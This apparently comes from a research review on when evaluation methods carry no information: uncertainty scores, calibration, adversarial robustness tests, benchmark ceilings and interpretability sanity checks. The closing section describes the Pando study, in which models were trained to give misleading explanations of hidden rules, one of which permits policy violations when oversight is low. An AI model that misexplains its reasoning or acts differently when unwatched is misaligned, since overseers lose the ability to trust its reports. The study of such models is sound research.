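Ensembles have the same problem. If three models are each certain of a different drug, they disagree as much as three answers allow, yet their average prediction is correct if all three drugs are equally good. This objection depends on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues mean the error of the average prediction, whereas Kirsch means the disagreement between models. Each model does lack information when it predicts only one of the three good drugs, even if the average is perfect.

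To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities. They took 468 questions from *MAQA* (2024), a collection of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from the AmbigQA dataset. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer as a fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 statements for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Counts from a second large collection of texts gave similar results.

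They then calculated how often each score ranked the one with higher epistemic uncertainty first out of two questions, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over six language models. MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* are the versions with estimated probabilities, and TriviaQA is a standard set of questions, each treated as having one right answer.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
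| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement among models was one of the best uncertainty scores on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on MAQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores performed below 0.5, so higher uncertainty tended to indicate a better match with the truth. A user would need to know how ambiguous each question was to tell when to reverse the reading.

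These results leave open whether the scores can detect wrong answers. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 nats by this definition because it does not match the Wikipedia frequencies, yet both answers are right. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model would match such frequencies even with unlimited data.

### Do the scores still find wrong answers?

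Two studies from 2026 measured whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The first, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), appeared in April and compared 16 scores on five language models. It used 539 sets of three related questions:

- The first question had one right answer.
- The second asked for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
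- The third lacked a detail needed to answer it, such as which tournaments "those tournaments" were. Here any definite answer counted as wrong, and only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as right.

The measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A researcher discards the answers with the highest uncertainty first and tracks the accuracy of the rest. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding every wrong answer before any right one scores 1. These are averages over the five models:

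| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer plus unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Semantic density measures how much probability the model assigns to answers close in meaning to its main answer. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers. Every score did worse on average once the questions included another source of uncertainty. All still beat random rejection, so the drop was less severe than in Tomov and colleagues' experiment.

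The two kinds of added uncertainty distorted the scores in opposite directions. If a question has ten equally good answers, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of 10%, so a score based on probability is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, even though any of the answers would be right. On the unclear questions, models usually answered one interpretation consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. At most 3.5% of responses requested clarification or refused to answer, but the prompt called for only the answer, in one sentence, which probably discouraged clarifying questions.

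Some combinations held up much better than the averages:

- **Llama-3.1-8B.** Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.61 with one right answer and 0.64 with several. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that small models may know only one of the answers and repeat it. If so, the score held up because the model knew less.
- **Qwen-2.5-14B.** The PRR for stated confidence fell only from 0.57 to 0.53 when unclear questions were added.
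- **GPT-5.4.** The PRR for stated confidence was 0.63 with one right answer and 0.54 with all three kinds of question.

Stated confidence was not always reliable. When questions had several right answers, its PRR fell from 0.76 to 0.08 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.86 to 0.30 for GPT-4.1, although the 0.86 is based on only 28 wrong answers. For GPT-5.6, the number of distinct answers among the samples had a PRR of −0.03 on these questions, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

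In June, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, reported similar results. Their table for Qwen3-14B gives these PRRs, after training a small network to predict errors from each score:

| Score | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| SAR | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.48 | 0.74 |
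| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.01 | 0.20 |

CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about its main answer by how much that answer differs from the other sampled answers. SAR gives more weight to words that matter for the meaning. Both worked fairly well on AmbigQA. Iterative prompting tests whether a model's answer changes when the prompt includes its earlier answers. It was designed to separate lack of knowledge from ambiguity, but it had almost no value on AmbigQA.

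Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to repair the scores by predicting how ambiguous each question is and using separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions. This raised the PRR of semantic entropy on AmbigQA from 0.42 to 0.51. But ambiguity may not explain all the improvement. On TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity raised the PRR of iterative prompting from 0.20 to 0.57, while the dataset's actual ambiguity labels left it at 0.20. Most of that gain probably came from other information the ambiguity predictor extracted from its inputs.

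### Calibration without information

Researchers often check whether uncertainty estimates are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. A constant estimate can pass this check. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated in a place where it rains on 30% of days, and the probe that gave every transcript a deception score of 0.30 could pass in the same way.

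The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), shows what this check misses. For the constant forecast it is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and both probabilities are correct. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.09.

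The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Resolution is the variance of the true frequencies across the different forecasts. It is zero for the constant forecast because there is only one group of days. For the second forecaster, it is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12. Both forecasters have a base-rate uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and a calibration error of zero.

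A developer can always make a useless score calibrated by replacing every value with the base rate. Calibration reports should therefore include resolution, or a measure of ranking such as AUROC or PRR. The Brier score alone is not enough, because it depends on the base rate. A constant 1% forecast for an event that happens 1% of the time has an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.0099.

### Simulation-based calibration

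Bayesian programs combine a prior with data to produce a posterior distribution, and a similar check can miss a program that ignores the data. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, describe simulation-based calibration checking (SBC), which works like this:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Run the program on the data and draw, for example, 99 values from the posterior it returns.
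4. Find the rank of the true value among these draws.
5. Repeat many times and check that all ranks are equally common.

A correct program passes this check, but so does one that returns its prior, as belief propagation does at its uniform fixed point. When a program returns its prior, the true value and the 99 draws are 100 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank.

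SBC can detect this failure if the ranking uses a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameter. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, after several papers had stated that SBC could never detect it. They recommend the likelihood, which is the probability of the data given the parameter value. The true value generated the data, so it usually fits them better than a random draw from the prior does.

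Suppose the parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data are one measurement whose noise also has standard deviation 1. The true value then has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time. With draws from a correct program, the figure would be 50%.

Modrák and colleagues tested a program that estimates two means from three data points. When it returned the prior, ranks based on the means themselves looked uniform, but ranks based on the likelihood revealed the problem after a handful of simulations. The usual check, which uses the means, missed the problem because its ranks were far from uniform both when the average of the data was high and when it was low, but the two errors cancelled when the simulations were pooled.

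Smaller omissions are harder to detect. When the program ignored one of three data points, the likelihood check needed about 20 simulations to detect the problem. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although checking the likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. SBC relies on simulated data, so passing it does not show that the model fits real data.

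Cai and colleagues use SBC to correct posteriors as well as to check them. They deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, and their method widened it by a factor of 3.08. But the method would not correct a program that returns the prior, because the prior's intervals already contain the true value as often as they should.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can also return an uninformative result, but the failure is easy to see. The method returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The researcher scores each possible answer by how poorly it fits the question, computes this score for the right answers to n calibration questions, and uses those scores to set a threshold. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

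For 95% coverage, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up and n is the number of calibration questions. With 19 calibration questions, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. With 18, k is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score, so the method has to include every possible answer. If the calibration questions and the new question come from the same source, the new score has a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, of being larger than all 18 calibration scores, so no threshold based on those scores can guarantee 95% coverage. 99% coverage requires at least 99 calibration questions.

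A user who asks a four-option question and gets all four options back can see that the method has not narrowed down the answer. The user can also see this when there are plenty of calibration questions but the score is useless, because a score that is random for every option produces sets that average about 3.8 of the four options, or 95% of them.

Readers can't detect this failure if a report gives only the coverage. A method that always returns every option has 100% coverage, so the report should also give the average size of the sets. Small sets can mislead too, because the guarantee is an average over all questions. If a model gives consistent wrong answers on 4% of questions, the sets for those questions may contain only the wrong answer while coverage over the whole test remains above 95%.

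## When does an attack or a benchmark say nothing about the model?

A robustness test counts how often an attack makes a model err, and a benchmark counts how often a model completes a task. A count of zero may mean that the model never errs or never succeeds, but the test might also return zero for almost any model. The best-documented case is image classifiers, where many published defenses seemed to stop every attack and then failed against a better one.

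### How an attack searches for an error

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Researchers set a limit ε on how much any pixel may change, often 8/255 of the range from black to white. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

Nobody can try every altered image, so most attacks follow the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, works like this:

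1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for each pixel. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel makes the right label less likely.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that has moved beyond ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 20 times, and check whether the label has changed.

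The errors an attack finds are real, but it may miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier makes errors that its gradients do not lead to. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple example in which a fragile classifier first rounds every pixel up to one of 255 levels. The images look the same, but the output is now flat between levels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in a saturated network. PGD therefore stays where it started, and the classifier scores as robust. The adversarial examples still exist, because a change of 8/255 moves a pixel by eight levels. Goodfellow used this example to criticize CLEVER, a score that uses gradients to estimate how large a change a classifier can withstand. CLEVER would rate this classifier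 as highly robust and give no warning.

Computer arithmetic can also reduce the gradient to zero. With two labels, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong one. If the right label's score is 110 higher, that probability is e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in overconfident ballot classifiers to numerical errors of this kind.

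### Nine published defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, while others altered the image at random or passed it through so many layers of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

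Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradients. For rounding, they ran the network as usual but calculated the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Accuracy with the defense alone fell to 0% for four, 5% and 9% for two, and 55% for the last, which had been tested on handwritten digits, an easier task. The two defenses without masked gradients trained the classifier on adversarial examples and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

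The paper lists five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack that sees only the classifier's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the changes fails on some images, although it could turn every image plain gray.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
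- Raising the limit ε does not make the attack more successful.

These signs catch some cases much better than others. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested three classifiers, and the table shows their accuracy. Every row uses ε = 8/255 except the one without a limit. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

| Attack | Trained against PGD | Trained against one-step attacks | Feature Scatter training |
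|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 71% | 87% |
| One-step | 35% | 77% | 71.5% |
| PGD | 29.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Outputs only | 39% | 1% | 67% |
| PGD without a limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 27.5% | 0% | 39% |

The second classifier is more accurate under a one-step attack than on unaltered images, yet PGD fools it every time. The third shows almost no warning signs, but AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 39%.

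*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for cases like the third. Many attacks try to raise the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. Suppose that moving right lowers the correct label's score by 3 per unit and the wrong label's by 1. The difference rises by 2, so the attack moves right, even if the only error lies to the left. The usual checks miss this problem because the gradient is neither zero nor noisy. Ma and colleagues built an attack that first tries to change each score separately. It lowered the robust accuracy of six of 17 defenses by more than 2% compared with the best earlier single attack.

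Gradients can also become masked by accident. Tursynbek and colleagues reported that some settings of a privacy-preserving training method seemed to make networks more robust. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) found that in some of these settings PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success, which suggests masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES, a widely used training method, sometimes produces classifiers that look more robust than they are.

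### Planting a known weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly, with a positive control:

1. Take a test image and keep every layer of the classifier except the last.
2. Generate random altered versions of the image, some well inside the limit ε and others exactly at it.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner versions, including the original, from the outer ones. Skip the image if it cannot do so perfectly.
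4. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Every outer version is now an adversarial example, so there is always an error to find.
5. Try about as many random guesses, to check that the error is not too easy to find.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks have since broken all 13 defenses.

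One of the defenses reportedly had a robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack used to evaluate it found the planted error in only 4% of cases, so it would have given a robust accuracy of 96% to classifiers whose true robust accuracy was zero. The evaluation code had let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and lowered the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less. Another defense rejected suspicious images, but its original evaluation used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

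Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the classifier had predicted rather than the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because the new classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defenses. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, easing it until the attack succeeds, and then checking that random guesses do much worse.

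### How reliable are the checks?

A well-known attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On one set of photographs, an automated version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The measure is relative, so an error that all 102 attacks miss does not lower any attack's score.

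The loss during an attack may not show how robust a classifier is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness, but its comparison of two classifiers does not settle the matter. Their average losses at the end of an attack were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, when pixels could change by up to 0.1. Their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%, but only when pixels could change by up to 0.2. At the 0.1 limit, the accuracies were 73% and 75%, so an informative measure would also have given similar values.

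Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no error exists within the limit. They avoid the problem of an incomplete search, but they can contain bugs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with planted errors and kept 206 errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps could find. Three verifiers still wrongly certified some of these networks as having no errors. Two of the three shared software that assumed a pooling layer's window and step were the same size. When the sizes differed, the software returned wrong results without a warning.

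These planted errors also show that a failed attack can prove little, although Zhou and colleagues trained the networks specifically to hide them. An annual competition for verifiers used a version of the benchmark in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that any claimed proof on that benchmark probably indicates a bug. For most other problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that when verifiers disagree, the one that claims an error must produce it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other verifier finds the error.

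### What zero successes rule out

Benchmarks have a similar problem when a model fails every task. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 50 trials, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 5.8%. The limit falls to 1.0% for 300 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. The common shortcut 3/n works well for large n but is too high for small samples. For seven trials it gives 43%, while the exact limit is 35%. The same limit applies to the failure rate after a perfect score, so a model that passes 50 of 50 trials could still fail 5.8% of the time.

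A success rate of 5.8% can matter a great deal if a user can try repeatedly. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 99.75%.

The trials must be independent. Suppose the 50 trials are ten attempts at each of five tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task. The researcher then has only five independent results, so the model might succeed on up to 45% of similar tasks.

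Scores near zero also make it hard to compare models. A model with a true success rate of 0.01% has a 99.5% chance of scoring zero on 50 trials, and a model with ten times that success rate has a 95.1% chance. The total variation distance between their score distributions is only 0.044.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts models in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, which Faisal (2026) calls "a special test setup" in *ARC Prize 2026*.

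The March scores correctly showed that those models failed, but not how close they were to succeeding. Consider an invented task that requires 50 correct steps in a row:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 0% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The first two models both score close to zero, although the second makes only a fifth as many errors per step. Reducing the second model's error rate tenfold raises the score from 0.5% to 61%. Researchers can see such progress earlier if they also record how many steps a model completes before its first error.

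Scores on the adapted setup have since reached the benchmark's ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, so these scores hardly distinguish the two models. The standard setup still separates them by 7.6 percentage points. Other measurements can remain useful at the ceiling. For example, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

### Where a test is informative

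Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes how much a test reveals at each level of ability. In a common version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that the task provides about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

This is highest when P is 50%, and approaches zero when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Adding up the information from all tasks gives the approximate standard error of the ability estimate, 1/√I. For 50 tasks of equal difficulty with a = 2:

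| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 12% | 21 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 1.8% | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| −3 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

If the model solves none of the 50 tasks, a lower ability estimate always fits the data better, so no finite estimate is best. The 5.8% limit still means that the model's ability is probably at least 1.4 units below the tasks' difficulty, but it could be far lower.

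Easier tasks fix this. For a model whose ability is two units below the difficulty of the 50 original tasks, ten tasks that match its ability provide information of 10, almost three times as much as the original 50.

To use the theory, researchers must know how difficult the tasks are. If every model fails a task, researchers cannot determine its difficulty from the models' results. Human results could help, but only if the tasks that people find hardest are also hardest for models. This version of the theory also assumes that a single ability explains all the results.

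### How the test setup can hide an ability

A benchmark score also depends on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines the harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and its context.

As of July 2026, no frontier model had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game with the official harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game after OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, which the official harness discarded, and the other summarized old context instead of cutting it off. With the official harness, the model scored 7.8% overall, as The Decoder reported. The failures on the later levels therefore did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve them.

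ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a standard setup to rank models, but not to conclude that a model lacks an ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted harness and 62.7% with the standard one. Higher spending does not explain the difference, because the adapted run cost $19,000 and the standard run cost $26,000.

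## Do interpretability tools tell us more than we could learn without them?

Some interpretability tools return pictures or sentences instead of a single score. This output nearly always looks sensible, so researchers need a comparison to tell whether it means anything. They can apply the same tool to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or put the same question to someone who has only the baseline information, such as the transcript of a conversation. A tool may describe a model correctly and in detail and still add nothing to what that person already knows.

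### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map is a heat map of the scores an attribution method gives to an image's pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that such a map should depend on the network's weights, because the weights contain everything the network has learned. In the simple model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. To test this dependence, they replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They did this for single layers, for the whole network, and cumulatively from the output back towards the input.

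Some maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. Those from Guided Backprop, a modified version of the gradient, looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network. A review of the original manuscript, published by the conference NeurIPS, lists integrated gradients among the methods whose maps stayed very similar, while plain gradients changed drastically as soon as the last layer was random. With a black baseline, integrated gradients scales each score by the pixel's brightness, so the picture can show through even when the gradients are noise. The researchers later corrected an earlier version of the paper, which had described Guided Backprop as completely unaffected by random weights. In *sanity checks saliency*, the notes to their code, they acknowledge that its maps do become distorted when the layers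 nearest the input are random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to report the digit and another the shape. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the answer, and the maps from a random network looked different. If an image contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it, so a map that barely changes when the network is randomized may only show that the image was too simple for the test.

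### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept. An SAE has too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model writes a description of each one from the texts that activate it most. A language model then uses the description to predict which words in other texts activate the latent, and the AUROC of these predictions is the interpretability score.

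In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They scored 100 latents per SAE for interpretability. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

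The high scores on random networks are correct. Suppose an input x equals Dz, where z is a long list of features of the text, almost all of them zero, and D is a matrix that packs them into fewer dimensions. A random layer W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the direction that represents each feature, but the same few features are active. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of language in this way, or even strengthen it. An SAE could then find a latent that responds to one word, and a description of that latent would be accurate even though the network learned nothing.

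In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. The scores did not reflect this difference. They did separate trained from random networks better when the models were small, and in earlier work on chess, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. A high score shows that a latent's description is accurate, but not that training created the latent.

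Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the patterns that activate them at random starting values, or allowed the directions to move only slightly, and trained the rest as usual. These are the scores they report for Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
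|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version that came closest on the first two measures could still learn a good deal, so "partly random" overstates how random it was. Each direction in this SAE could move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. Moving that far allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other chosen direction, while two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

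A test with a known answer gives stronger evidence. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. All four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test every finding about a network against randomized versions of it. If T is the score of the finding, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the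 number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p down to 1/21, or 0.048, but only if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of linear probe, each with 100 random networks:

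- **Whether a film review is positive, in BERT.** Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **The location of places, in Pythia-160M.** The model's word embeddings already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After random layers had processed them, the figure was still about 38%. The last trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, although the improvement itself was small.

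BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. A random network passes on much of what is in its input, so a probe can often tell a good review from a bad one by the words in it. Comparing BERT with a random network therefore measures what training added. If a developer only wants to know whether a probe can detect something, guessing is a fair baseline.

The choice of random network also matters. In the third experiment, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. If they had randomized the embeddings too, the comparison would have attributed to those layers what the embeddings already contained. Other options include randomizing one block, using a checkpoint from early in training, and shuffling the labels.

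In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to examine claims that word embeddings contain human knowledge about things. They predicted people's descriptions of everyday concepts from BERT's embeddings and scored 0.25 on one dataset, where the method's upper limit was 0.27. With shuffled descriptions, they still scored 0.10. They call the shuffled scores nearly the same as the originals, but these numbers do not support that. The result does show that the original score should be compared with 0.10 rather than zero.

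Even an explanation that passes a comparison with random networks may not be the only one that fits. Suppose a network copies its input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation based only on A matches the network's behavior on every input, and so does one based only on B. A researcher has to intervene to find out that both are incomplete, for example by setting B to 1 when X is 0. The output then becomes 1, but the explanation based on A predicts 0.

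### The most a tool can add

A tool can pass all these tests and still be useless to someone who could get the same information by asking the model. To measure how much tools add beyond asking, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden rules. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields in a description to answer yes or no. In one scenario, a model might violate a policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

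A third of the models learned to explain their answers honestly, and a third learned to give confident explanations based on fields the rule ignores. The rest learned no explanations. An auditor, GPT-5.1, saw a model's answers to ten inputs, sometimes with extra information from one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the guessed rule to 90 other inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

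0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term contains the conditional mutual information, which measures, in nats, how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the output only repeats information already in these, both the conditional mutual information and the gain in accuracy are zero.

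The proof depends on how much a tool changes the probability that the answer is yes. An ideal predictor's accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between that probability and ½, so a tool can improve accuracy only by changing it. By Pinsker's inequality, the average change is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

A gain of five percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats. The limit is useful only when the tool reveals little, because at 0.5 nats it already allows a gain of 50 points, the largest possible on a yes-or-no question. It also applies only to ideal predictors. A real auditor may overlook something in the examples that a tool points out, or may be distracted by a tool that an ideal predictor would ignore.

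### Which tools helped

The table gives the auditor's accuracy in percent on the 90 new inputs, averaged over 240 models per column:

| Extra information | No explanations | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
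| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models' explanations of themselves were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as using any tool. When they were not, gradients and relevance patching, a method related to attribution patching, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, which translates activations from intermediate layers into words, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did SAEs or circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another.

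Relevance patching made the auditor much better at identifying the fields in the rule. For models without explanations, it raised the auditor's score, which rewards naming the right fields and penalizes naming wrong ones, from 62% to 78%. Much of this advantage disappeared because the auditor still had to guess the exact thresholds. With only three examples instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points.

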